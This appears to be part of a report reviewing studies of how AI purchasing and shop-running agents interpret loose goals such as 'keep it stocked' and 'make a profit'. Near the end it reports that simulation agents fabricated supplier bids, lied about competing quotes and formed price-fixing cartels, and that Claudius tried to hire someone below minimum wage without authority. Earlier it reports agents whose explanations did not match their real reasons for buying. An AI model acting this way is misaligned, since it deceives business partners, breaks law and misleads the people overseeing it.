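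One task offers a three-star hotel in Hell's Kitchen for $148 and a four-star hotel in Times Square for $281, with guest scores of 8.0 and 8.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 choose the cheaper hotel whichever hotel is listed first. Gemma3 4B and Phi-4 Mini choose the four-star hotel. Neither choice is a mistake, since nobody said what the traveler cares about.

Some models choose almost entirely by position. Llama 3.2 1B picked the first hotel every time, and Mistral 7B did so 99.5% of the time. *PriceBench* calls five such models position-locked and excludes them. It also excludes Qwen3 1.7B, which didn't give usable answers, leaving 23 models. If a test puts the cheaper hotel first half the time, an agent that always takes the first option buys the cheaper hotel in half the trials and looks indifferent to price. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, warn of the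 same problem in any evaluation based on choices.

Among the models that respond significantly to price, the weight on log price ranges from −7.02 for GPT-5.4 to −0.40 for Qwen3 30B-A3B. Two others, Gemma3 1B and Phi-2, barely respond to price. Larger models tend to be more price-sensitive, with a correlation of 0.62 between log size and price sensitivity across 15 models with published weights and sizes. In the Qwen3 family, however, the smallest of the three engaged models is the most sensitive.

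These weights depend on the test as well as the model. With three hotels to choose from instead of two, GPT-5.4's weight shrinks to −4.91 and Qwen3 30B-A3B's grows to −2.20, so the gap between them falls from 18-fold to a bit more than twofold. The ranking of the models stays mostly the same (a rank correlation of 0.88), so it is probably more reliable than the weights themselves.

Models differ in whether they respond to price differences in dollars or in percentages. An extra $20 adds 20% to the price of a $100 room but only 2.5% to that of an $800 room, so it matters less on the $800 room to a buyer who thinks in percentages and equally on both to a buyer who counts dollars. Of the 21 models with a clear price response, dollars better explained the choices of ten, percentages better explained those of another ten, and one was a tie. The most price-sensitive models, including GPT-5.4, lean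 toward dollars. A purchasing agent that counts dollars would put as much effort into saving $5 on a $500 order as on a $20 one, which is sensible if the manager cares about the total bill.

The second is that several models preferred slightly more expensive hotels to the cheapest ones. *PriceBench* sorts prices into ten bands of equal size, with the lowest covering roughly $45 to $120. With other measured attributes equal, GPT-5.4 Nano scored hotels in the second band 0.62 units higher than those in the first, which makes its odds of choosing one about 1.9 times as high. GPT-5.4 Mini and five smaller models showed the same preference more weakly. *PriceBench* suggests that these models treat the cheapest hotels as suspicious. People reason this way too, and it is often wise, but an office manager who wants the lowest price might be surprised that the agent skipped it.

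Besides price, models weigh review scores, star ratings and brand without being told to. GPT-5.4 Nano gave review scores unusually heavy weight, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave star ratings more weight than any other model did. Eleven of the 23 models favored all five big hotel chains over independent hotels with the same measured attributes. GPT-5.4 favored the Wyndham group especially strongly, but that group contains only five of the 179 hotels, and one well-located property near Penn Station could explain the result.

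These results all come from snap judgments. The models could use at most 16 tokens (word fragments) to answer and were not told to reason first, so an agent that opens several pages and compares them might choose differently.

### When a discount stands in for a low price

Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, built copies of six websites, including Amazon, Google Flights and Airbnb, and let agents browse them on their own. The researchers gave 14 errands, such as "Buy headphones", to OpenAI's Operator and to agents running on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. In some runs the prompt described a shopper with a particular value or preference, while in the baseline runs it gave only the errand.

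When given no preference, the agents tended to buy cheaper products. On average, the headphones they chose were at the 9th percentile of available prices, the milk at the 28th and the shoes at the 42nd. In their written reasoning, they often cited affordability, or star ratings when prices were unclear. The tendency to buy cheaper products is plausible, but the exact percentiles are not very reliable because the 55 completed baseline runs were spread across 14 errands, or about four purchases each.

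When the researchers told the agents that the shopper valued frugality, agents in the headphones task consistently chose the first pair with a discount badge, even when comparable pairs without a badge cost less. One agent chose a pair marked down from $107.99 to $89.99 because it seemed to offer good value.

The prompt defined frugality as restraint in buying things and resourceful use of what one already has, in service of long-term goals. A low price is only a rough proxy for that, since the most frugal choice might be to keep the old headphones. A discount is in turn not a very good proxy for a low price, because it measures the drop from an earlier price that the seller chose. The $89.99 pair is $18 below its old price, but if a similar pair sells for $60 with no discount badge, choosing by the badge costs about $30 more.

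The answer can go wrong at each extra link, and the manager in the coffee example would have trouble spotting where it did, because an explanation like "I chose a discounted item to save you money" sounds fine. The last link is also the easiest for sellers to control, since raising the "original" price costs them nothing.

The study's own definitions show how easily an agent can treat a discount as a saving. One of its stated preferences, "cost savings", means a measurable reduction in spending compared with a baseline. A discount badge fits that description almost word for word, so an agent that follows badges under this instruction is arguably doing what it was told. The researchers also counted both applying a discount filter and picking the lowest price as signs of a frugal choice, so it is not very surprising that agents accept both measures too.

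Badges may also shorten the search. When the prompt included a value, GPT-4o took an average of 2.6 steps in tasks with promotional badges and 5.9 in tasks without them. The two sets of tasks were partly different, so badges may not explain the whole gap, although the effect remained when the researchers controlled for task type.

An agent can build the same kind of chain when it can't see a price. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) quotes an agent choosing between two children's shirts under a $50 limit. Neither search result showed a price, and the agent counted Walmart as a point in favor of one shirt because it considered the retailer "more likely to have under-$50 pricing". Using the retailer's name as a proxy for price is reasonable when the agent can't check the price, but unnecessary when it can open the page.

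Buecheler and colleagues measured how much extra an agent will pay for a product with a badge, using 113,472 trials with headphones and coffee machines. They took two matched products, added a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one of them, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six of the conditions looked equally powerful, each winning at least 95% of choices, but the price increases needed to cancel their effects ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Most of the named models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are old by now, so the method will probably stay useful longer than these figures.

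### Positions, ratings and a change of model

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop called ACES (Agentic e-Commerce Simulator) that shows eight products in two rows of four. The prompt asks the agent to find a good product for someone who hasn't "specified particular requirements", and to use its best judgment about what would suit a typical person. The researchers shuffled the positions, varied prices, ratings and review counts, and assigned tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. They ran 500 scenarios in each of eight categories, from staplers to washing machines.

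The price weights were similar for all three main models (−1.62 for Claude Sonnet 4, −1.61 for GPT-4.1 and −2.19 for Gemini 2.5 Flash), but the exchange rates differed. For GPT-4.1, the rating weight was 8.30, so an extra tenth of a star added 0.83 to the score. Dividing by the price weight gives 0.83 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 0.51, and exp(0.51) ≈ 1.67, so a product rated 4.6 could cost 67% more than an otherwise identical one rated 4.5 and be just as likely to sell.

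| Price increase that cancels the advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 higher rating | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113% | 91% | 17% |

Few managers would pay two-thirds more for a product rated a tenth of a star higher, and presumably none would pay double for one because it was higher on the page. GPT-4.1 favored products in the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 those in the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash those in the two on the right. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and strong position effects also appeared when the products came as a list of data with no page layout.

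Stating a preference helped much more. When Allouah and colleagues added "The user is price sensitive" to the prompt that told agents to ignore position, GPT-4.1's price weight went from about −1.6 to −9.2. The other two models also changed sharply. By the same arithmetic, a tenth of a star was now worth a price increase of only 2% to 5%, depending on the model. Position still affected Claude Sonnet 4 despite the instruction to ignore it, but a place in the top row was now worth a price increase of about 11% instead of 113%. The five added words removed most of the problem, which is a good reason for managers who care about price to say so.

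Agents given the default prompt were not always sensitive to price. In a separate test, eight listings were identical except that one cost 1% less. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one 9% of the time, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed 64% of the time. With a 10% discount, the newer models nearly always chose it. Some agents wrote that they had chosen the "standard" price, or that the lower one might be a display error, much like the hotel models that avoided the lowest prices. Others hadn't noticed a difference.

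Leaving the criterion open also sends many customers to the same few products. Across 1,000 shuffled trials, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the stapler category, no agent chose the Amazon Basics or Arrow products. Human shoppers have favorites too, but their preferences differ from person to person. If thousands of offices give the same model the same loose instruction, they will tend to make the same choice, even when it is a bad one.

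Replacing the model can change that choice. While the researchers were writing the paper, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The catalog stayed the same, but the most popular office lamp and toilet paper each changed brands, and one Fitbit's share fell by 25 percentage points. The preview had chosen products in the bottom row slightly more often, while the new version chose those in the top row more often. An office that kept the same instruction would have received different goods after the update. The project's later poster, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, features GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and again reports that position effects differ by model.

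### Ratings first, then price

The weights in ACES suggest that an agent gives up a bit of one attribute to get a bit more of another. Another set of experiments suggests that agents follow something closer to a ranked list of rules.

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran over 80,000 trials with 17 models. They used ABxLab, software that edits a web page before the agent sees it. The agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put one product in the cart. The products came from the same category and had similar ratings and prices. In two-thirds of the main trials, one page also included a sentence such as "This product is a best seller!"

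When ratings differed, most models usually chose the higher-rated product. A higher rating raised the chance of selection by 62 percentage points for GPT-5 and 81 for o4 Mini, while a lower price raised it by only 25 and 12 points. When the researchers used pairs with equal ratings, the effect of a lower price rose to 76 points for GPT-5, which bought the cheaper product about 88% of the time. For o3, the effect rose from 15 points to 83. The effect disappeared when the researchers also made the displayed prices equal, so the agents had been responding to the price and not to some other feature of the cheaper products.

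The agents seem to compare ratings first and use price only to break ties. The equal-rating pairs were different products from the original ones, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable, but the jump is too large and too common for that to explain it. In a further test with six models, even a price twice as high had only a modest effect, which suggests that the agents responded mainly to which product was cheaper and much less to how much cheaper it was. *PriceBench* suggests that the amount does matter, because GPT-5.4's score for a hotel keeps falling as the price rises. The two benchmarks use different models and displays, and it isn't clear which better represents a working agent.

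Stating a preference reversed the order. With the sentence "The user is on a tight budget", price dominated and the other attributes mostly stopped mattering. Cherep and colleagues describe such preferences as acting "almost like hard rules". The ABxLab agents behaved much as if they had interpreted "prioritize cheap" strictly, using other attributes only to break ties. In ACES, the price-sensitive agents still gave ratings some weight, but a tenth of a star was worth at most 5%, so they were also close to the strict reading.

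Product position also mattered in ABxLab, but in a different direction. With ratings matched, most models favored the product they viewed second, while GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first almost regardless of other factors. A bias toward the top of the page in one shop and toward the last page opened in another is more likely a side effect of how the options are presented to the model than a preference.

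### Would people have chosen the same?

An agent's unusual default does no harm if the person it is buying for shares it. Cherep and colleagues gave their original pairs to 30 people, who made 50 choices each. A better rating raised the chance of selection by 5 percentage points, a lower price by 9, and an added sentence by 10. Only the effect of the added sentence was statistically distinguishable from zero. On average, the attributes tested changed the chance of selection by about 7 points for people, less than for any of the models.

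The 30 people may have had strong but different preferences about price, even though its average effect was only 9 points. If three of them always bought the cheaper product and the other 27 ignored price, the average effect would be 10 points. Repeated runs of one model are more like asking one person repeatedly. The contrast with people still matters, because an agent that applies one firm rule to everyone will be badly wrong about some of them.

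Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, make this easier to see. They gave 30 small jobs to 100 Americans and six models, mostly in 2024, so the models are historical. In 21 of the 30 jobs, all six models differed significantly from the people. Three of the jobs involved paying extra for something the instruction didn't mention:

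| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit basket: $50 at a farmers' market or $45 at a chain store | 76% chose the market | Claude always did; the other five did at most 5% of the time |
| Battery: $15 from a shop that keeps data private or $12.50 from one that sells it | 70% chose the private shop | all six always did |
| Flight: pay more for the lowest emissions | 28% did | from 0% to about 50% |

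Given an instruction that didn't cover local sellers or data, five models refused to pay 11% more to support a local seller but paid 20% more for privacy every time. What they treat as worth paying for depends on the job, so "frugal by default" is too simple a description of them.

Matching the public's average wouldn't fix this. Suppose 60% of people would pay for the greener product. An agent that always buys it is wrong for 40% of users, while one that buys it 60% of the time, to match the public, is wrong for 48% (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6). Arunasalam and colleagues conclude that an assistant should follow the preferences of the particular person it works for, which means asking about them or remembering them. Of the models they tested, only GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 asked, and only occasionally, about the size of a tip or which stocks the person was interested in.

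The human figures are also limited because participants weren't spending their own money. People may be more generous to farmers' markets in a survey than when they pay.

### What a weight can't tell

A weight summarizes what an agent bought, but different readings of an instruction can lead to the same purchases. An agent that leans toward cheap hotels may have taken "book a room" to mean "book a cheap room", or it may have assumed that a typical traveler is on a budget. It may also have learned from its training text that recommendations usually mention a good price, without forming any view about this traveler. Each case needs a different correction. A manager could correct the assumption about the traveler by stating the budget, but a habit learned from training text might return the next time the wording changes.

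Averages can also merge two readings into one that the agent never used. If an agent treats "good" as "cheapest" in half its runs and as "best rated" in the other half, its estimated weights might resemble those of an agent that balances price and quality every time. But someone placing a single order would get either the cheapest or the best-rated product from the first agent, and a compromise between price and quality from the second.

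Asking an agent to explain its purchases helps only a little. The ACES prompt asks the agent to state any assumptions about the user's needs, which is better than no explanation. But Gebreegziabher and colleagues found agents that named the shopper's values and then bought on some other basis. One agent that was supposed to value innovation justified buying organic milk by calling it innovative. Such an explanation shows how the agent can defend a purchase, but it may not give the actual reason for it.

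Most of these designs also give the agent no way to ask a question. *PriceBench* accepts only a letter, and Buecheler and colleagues accept only "Left" or "Right". In ACES, the prompt tells the agent to use its judgment and buy something, and an ABxLab trial ends when a product goes in the cart or after ten actions. An agent that would normally ask about the budget could not, so the results show what agents guess when they have to, but give little evidence of how often they would guess if they could ask. The designs also assume a person with settled preferences, but some shoppers work out what they want only as they see the options.

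GPT-5.4 is the newest model for which these studies report detailed weights, and the models of late 2026 may choose differently. Some failures should become less common as models improve. For example, missing a slightly lower price is a plain error, and newer models in ACES made it less often. But better models have no similar reason to converge on how much extra to pay for a tenth of a star in rating, because the right amount depends on who is paying.

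### The unit-price question

None of these experiments shows whether agents look for the lowest unit price or the lowest total cost, the choice that mattered most for the coffee order. A test would have to vary pack size to distinguish the two. ACES includes toilet paper and toothpaste, but each listing keeps the same pack size across trials, so a 10% price increase raises both the total cost and the unit price by 10%. An agent guided by either would respond the same way. ABxLab removed multipacks and products with stated quantities from its catalog because they would have complicated the price comparison.

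One of the ten ABxLab sentences, "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", changes the quantity. It halves the unit price without changing the total price, and it was the second most effective sentence, after an endorsement from the review site Wirecutter. This suggests that agents value getting more for the same money. It doesn't show whether they would choose a lower unit price over a lower total, because the offer lowers the unit price without raising the total.

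The closest test using unit prices is in *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), which asks a model to choose between two brands of diapers. It fixes Huggies at 30 cents per diaper and varies Pampers from 25 to 40 cents in one-cent steps. Because the model is given the unit prices, the test can't show whether it would calculate them itself or choose by them rather than by the price of the whole pack.

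No published test appears to vary pack size or use an instruction to buy something "cheap". The closest wordings are "tight budget", "price sensitive" and "frugality", which describe the shopper and leave the agent to work out what that means for the purchase. It is therefore untested whether agents read "cheap" as the lowest unit price, though it may seem likely that they do.

The experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could vary price and pack size independently and estimate a weight for each:

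U = *a* × ln(total price) + *b* × ln(pack size)

The logarithm of the unit price is ln(total price) − ln(pack size), so an agent that compares unit prices would have *b* = −*a*, for example −2 on price and +2 on size. An agent that considers only the total price would have *b* = 0, and a value in between would mean that it compromises or switches between the two criteria. If the prompt also gave how much coffee the office drinks and how long it keeps, the same data could show whether the agent accounts for waste. If it does, a larger bag at the same price should score higher only up to the amount the office can finish before it goes stale.

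## Simulated and real shops: what agents make of "keep it stocked" and "make a profit"

An agent choosing between two hotels or eight staplers only has to decide which one to pick. A shopkeeper also has to decide how many to order, balancing the risk of running out against the waste of unsold stock. "Keep it stocked" doesn't settle the quantity, because it leaves out how often the shelf may run empty, which retailers call the service level.

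### How empty may the shelf be?

Operations researchers have worked on this since 1951 as the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who must buy tomorrow's papers today and can't sell the leftovers. The *shortage cost* is what the seller loses on each missed sale, and the *surplus cost* is the loss on each unsold copy. One more copy is worth buying as long as the chance that it sells, times the shortage cost, exceeds the chance that it doesn't, times the surplus cost. The two sides balance at the order size *q* where

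P(demand ≤ *q*) = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost)

The left side is the chance of not running out, so the formula gives the most profitable service level.

Suppose an item costs $1, sells for $3 and is worthless at the end of the week. A missed sale loses $2 of profit and an unsold item loses $1, so profit is highest when the chance of not running out is 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or about 67%. If weekly demand follows a bell curve with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, the shop should order about 44 items. If the manager says "keep it stocked" and means "run out in only 1% of weeks", the shop needs about 63.

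| | Order 44 | Order 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks in which the shop runs out | 34% | 1% |
| Share of demand it meets | 94% | 99.9% |
| Average number thrown out per week | 6 | 23 |
| Average weekly profit | **$69** | $57 |

With the smaller order, the shelf runs out one week in three, which few managers would call "stocked", but the shop still meets 94% of demand. An agent that reports only one of these figures can make the same policy look bad or good. The larger order makes financial sense only if each missed sale costs the shop $99, which might be true of a medicine but is unlikely for a bag of chips.

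A missing fact, such as whether the stock expires, can matter as much as the choice of goal. If leftovers don't spoil and cost only 5 cents a week to store, the best service level rises to about 98% and the most profitable stock level to about 60. The two readings then nearly agree, and the agent has little reason to ask which one the manager meant, so it should check the expiry date before asking.

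An agent that orders badly may have misread the goal, lacked a fact, or followed some other aim, such as pleasing a customer. These causes are easier to tell apart in a simulation, because the researchers know exactly what they told the agent.

### A clear goal and the wrong order

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, gave five models 20 rounds of the newsvendor problem with an explicit goal. The agent had to maximize expected profit in one version and, in the other, minimize the gap between its profit and what perfect foresight would have earned. The best order is the same in both versions. The researchers tested whether framing the goal as a loss would change the agents' appetite for risk, as it can for people, and found no sign that it did.

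Most of the models instead stuck too close to average demand. Zhao and colleagues measure this with an anchoring factor α:

order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand)

An α of 0 gives the best order and an α of 1 gives the average. GPT-4o scored 1 and 0.925. GPT-4.1 scored 0.405, although the paper's introduction lists it among the models that overcame the bias. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.375, which puts the average between its order and the best one. In the example above, where the best order is about 44, GPT-4o would order roughly 40, GPT-4.1 roughly 43 and DeepSeek-V3 roughly 38. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring.

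These agents understood the goal and had the information they needed, but they calculated the quantity badly. A prompt that encouraged slower reasoning cut the factor for Qwen-2.5-72B from 0.7 to 0.255. All five models date from 2025 or earlier. A current agent that can run code would probably compute the ratio directly, at least when it has both costs.

Another test let stock carry over between periods and made delivery times uncertain. Qwen-2.5-72B held nearly seven periods' worth of stock and ran out in 26% of periods, while DeepSeek-V3 held less than two and ran out in 54%. GPT-4.1 ran out in only 25% of periods with 2.4 periods' worth of stock, at about half of Qwen's cost, so a preference for caution over thrift doesn't fully explain Qwen's large stock.

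### Seeing the problem and ordering badly anyway

A bad order can come from a wrong belief about the world or from a poor response to a correct belief. To separate the two, *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) has agents restock an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. The agents know the prices, and their goal is to minimize total cost. Shipping a unit by sea costs $4 and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and takes one. Holding a unit costs $1 a week, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. Under the newsvendor formula, those last two costs imply a service level of 20 ÷ (20 + 1), or about 95%.

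The agents can't directly observe six conditions that drive these costs, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, and have to infer them from noisy weekly reports. They must also write down their reasoning with every order, and a separate model checks whether it identifies the real problem.

Deb and Krishnan compare each agent with two programs. One restocks to a fixed level every week and ignores all warning signs. The other receives the same reports as the agent, updates its probability estimates by Bayes' rule, and picks the cheapest action from a short list.

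skill = (simple rule's cost − agent's cost) ÷ (simple rule's cost − Bayesian program's cost)

Each model ran once on each of 50 scenarios. In one scenario, costs were $9,101 with the simple rule, $6,932 with the Bayesian program and $8,539 with Claude Sonnet 5. Claude's skill score was 0.26 because its saving over the simple rule was 26% of the Bayesian program's.

| | Problems it noticed | Average skill | Correctly diagnosed weeks that still ended in a shortage |
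|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | **0.62** | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% |

All four models noticed most problems, usually within a week, yet two of them did worse on average than a rule that notices nothing.

Claude Sonnet 5 ordered too little stock, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ordered too much. In one scenario, Claude correctly reported that the port was congested, but it counted 104 units stuck behind that port as cover and ordered nothing, although it had been out of stock for two weeks. DeepSeek correctly identified a two-week canal closure, but it ordered 80 more units when 117 were already on the way and demand was about 20 a week. The shortage figures alone would make DeepSeek look better because they leave out the cost of its extra stock.

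Those figures need careful interpretation. Shortages were more common in weeks the agents diagnosed correctly than in stressed weeks they missed, probably because severe trouble is easier to notice. The Bayesian program also had the exact probabilities behind the simulation, while the agents had only a description in words, so missing data accounts for some of the gap between them. It can't explain why the agents did worse than the simple rule, which used none of the warning signs.

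This makes an agent's stated assumptions a weaker safeguard for a manager. A note such as "the port is congested, so I'm holding off" sounds prudent and is right about the congestion, but the mistake is in how much the agent orders.

### More sales or more margin

A manager who adds a few words about strategy may change what the agent takes the goal to be, whereas the newsvendor framings changed only the wording. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Akarlar (2025) had GPT-4o set the price and advertising budget for a simulated online shop over 52 weeks. The product cost $50 a unit. Both of the study's instructions asked for maximum profit, one through "aggressive volume expansion" and the other through "premium pricing and margin expansion."

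Under the volume instruction, the agent cut the price to as little as $50. At that price, a sale contributes nothing toward the shop's $3,000 weekly overhead, and the agent lost $99,090 over the year. The simulation's trust score, which raises later demand, reached its maximum by week 12. Under the margin instruction, the agent raised the price to $150 and made $1.62 million, but trust fell from 0.70 to 0.36 according to the paper's text, or 0.47 according to its summary table. By week 50, demand had dropped by half.

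A third instruction asked for both long-term profit and trust, and produced $1.34 million with trust at 0.65. Over a single year, the margin instruction did better than this balanced one. The harm from the margin instruction would appear mostly in the following year, which the simulation doesn't cover, so which instruction is better depends on the period measured, as it did for the coffee.

On a literal reading of the volume instruction, selling at cost was a mistake, because profit was the stated goal and volume only the means. But many companies accept losses to gain market share, and an employee told to prioritize growth might ask how much the company was willing to lose. The instruction set no such limit. When Akarlar added one, a fixed rule against thin margins, the agent made $658,000 under the same volume instruction.

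Akarlar's own system, which also forecasts the effect of each price, made $1.52 million under the volume instruction and $1.96 million under the margin one. But its prompt named long-term profit and trust as the objective whichever strategy the company favored, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the better tool from that of the better instruction. The results also appear to come from one run per condition.

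### A flat rate or a fitted line

Sometimes the gap between an instruction and an agent's criterion lies in the form of the formula. Pandey and Mody (2026), in *AI in Manufacturing*, asked eight models to find overpriced parts in the purchasing records of a fictional carmaker. Pandey founded OptiSpend AI, which sells software for this job, and so has a commercial interest in showing that unaided models fail.

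The brief explained that a fair price should scale with a part's weight. That can mean a flat price per kilogram, or a fixed charge plus an amount per kilogram. In the data, it meant the latter:

fair price = €0.498 + €4.070 × weight in kg

By this formula, a 0.18 kg bracket should cost about €6.80 per kilogram and a 0.94 kg housing about €4.60. An agent that uses a flat rate will flag a fairly priced bracket and miss an overpriced housing. In one run, GPT-5.5 chose a flat €5.30, flagged 19 fairly priced parts and missed both overpriced ones. It claimed savings of about €1.33 million, when the true figure was €276,007. Every run that fitted a line found both overpriced parts, and no run that used a flat rate did. Agents could have used the records to check which reading was right, but none did in the runs that chose the wrong one.

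The brief also asked for annual savings, but the records covered 15 months. Only one of the 24 runs adjusted for this, and skipping the adjustment overstates savings by 25%. Eight runs found both parts, two found one and 14 found neither. Six of those 14 barely tested judgment, because one model couldn't fit the price data into its input and another got stuck repeating itself.

OptiSpend uses ordinary code to fit the line, and models only to classify files and read drawings. It found both overpriced parts with seven of the eight models. However, its designers knew what counted as overpriced, wrote that definition into the code, and corrected the method after an earlier version missed one of the parts in the same dataset. The result shows that an agent stops choosing different criteria once somebody has fixed one in advance. It gives no evidence that the software could find the right criterion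 for a problem its designers hadn't studied.

### Claudius opens a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month that year in the company's San Francisco office, in partnership with the safety company Andon Labs. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, email suppliers, take notes, change prices and chat with customers on Slack, the office messaging service. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

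Claudius's task was to "generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products." The prompt gave a starting balance and stated that the business would go bankrupt below $0. It also gave the machine's capacity, with an instruction not to order far beyond it. The published part of the prompt includes no profit target, time period, minimum margin or discount policy. It did state that Claudius could ask Andon Labs questions for free, so by the earlier arithmetic even a small doubt about pricing would have justified asking.

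The shop lost money, most steeply on tungsten cubes, which became a craze after an employee requested them as a joke. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without researching what they cost, though it had the tools to do so. It then bought a lot of them and sold them for less than it had paid.

Missing data can't explain the discounts. Customers talked Claudius into giving them numerous discount codes and into lowering other prices after it had quoted them. It gave away a bag of chips and even a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned why it offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff, who made up "99%" of its customers, Claudius called this an excellent point. It announced a plan to drop discount codes but was offering them again within days. Claudius could state the objection and plan a remedy, so it presumably understood that discounts reduce profit. Anthropic suspects that training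 as a helpful assistant made the model much too willing to grant requests, though poor memory may also be part of why the discounts returned.

A wish to please customers doesn't explain all of Claudius's missed profits either. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Accepting would have pleased the customer and made up to $85, but Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop had the same drink for free. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, when it moved Sumo Citrus from $2.50 to $2.95. Claudius did reorder when supplies ran low, so it handled "keep it stocked" better than "make a profit." Low stock gives an agent an obvious trigger to act, which a missed chance to earn money doesn't.

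### Better tools and a bad manager

By the end of the year the shop was doing much better, and few weeks ended in a loss. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) credits several changes. Newer models took over, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It still had to go through a person to make a purchase.

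One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a product request. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. This fixed the metal cube problem without changing the goal.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent named Seymour Cash, which turned "make a profit" into numerical targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. One of its messages set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 and banned prices below a 50% margin. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up the whole sale, not just part of the margin. This is an example of Goodhart's law, since Claudius's generosity shifted to concessions the targets didn't cover.

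Seymour Cash, the shop's chief executive agent, denied more than 100 requests from Claudius, the shopkeeper, to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight for every one it denied. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence." Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money in spite of its chief executive, and notes that both agents ran on the same underlying model. A second opinion from the same model is likely to have the same weaknesses. An agent with a separate job, making custom T-shirts and other merchandise, worked out better.

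Anthropic changed the models, tools, prompts and staff over the same period, and customers had grown tired of haggling, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

The agents still missed limits that nobody had written down. When asked to lock in a price for a large delivery of onions in January, both were ready to sign until an employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It also had no authority to hire anyone. In both cases the agents seem to have understood profit, but they needed a rule about which commitments require approval.

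### When the number is the whole goal

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the business. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent emails suppliers, stocks a machine, sets prices and pays daily fees, while software simulates the suppliers and customers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor, which lasts a simulated year and adds suppliers who try to cheat the agent. The score is the money left at the end, which gives "make a profit" an exact measure and a fixed period.

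Agents have become good at making a profit. Starting with $500, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 on average and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500, according to Futurism. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (August 2026) reported a record average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, but it describes those runs as competitive, so the figures may not be directly comparable.

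Opus 5 reached its result partly by fabricating supplier bids. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and planned to turn a rival into a dependent customer so that it could dictate the rival's prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* also reports that the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. These agents understood the goal but treated honesty and competition law as outside it. Claudius did the opposite and gave its profits away to be nice.

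An agent that behaves better can earn less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model engaged in less price-fixing than earlier Claude models and showed none of their deception, but also ended the year with less money. A company that chooses a purchasing agent by final balance alone would tend to pass over the more honest one. It would do better to test conduct separately, or to state limits on conduct along with the profit target.

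### Eggs without a stove

Real shops also expose gaps that simulation designers didn't think to include. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), agents were by then running seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related organizations, deciding what to stock, what to charge and where to buy. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two larger businesses, a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

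An agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, manages the café. In the first week of stocking it, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf for the strangest purchases. These accounts come from an Andon Labs post quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

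The egg mistake came from a missing fact that Mona could have learned by asking a barista. With the tomatoes, Mona had noticed a real problem, waste, but addressed it by choosing a product that keeps for a long time and ruins the sandwich. *Meet Mona* (Daily Sabah, 2026) reported in early May that the café had made a little over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. A new café may well lose money in its first weeks under a human manager too.

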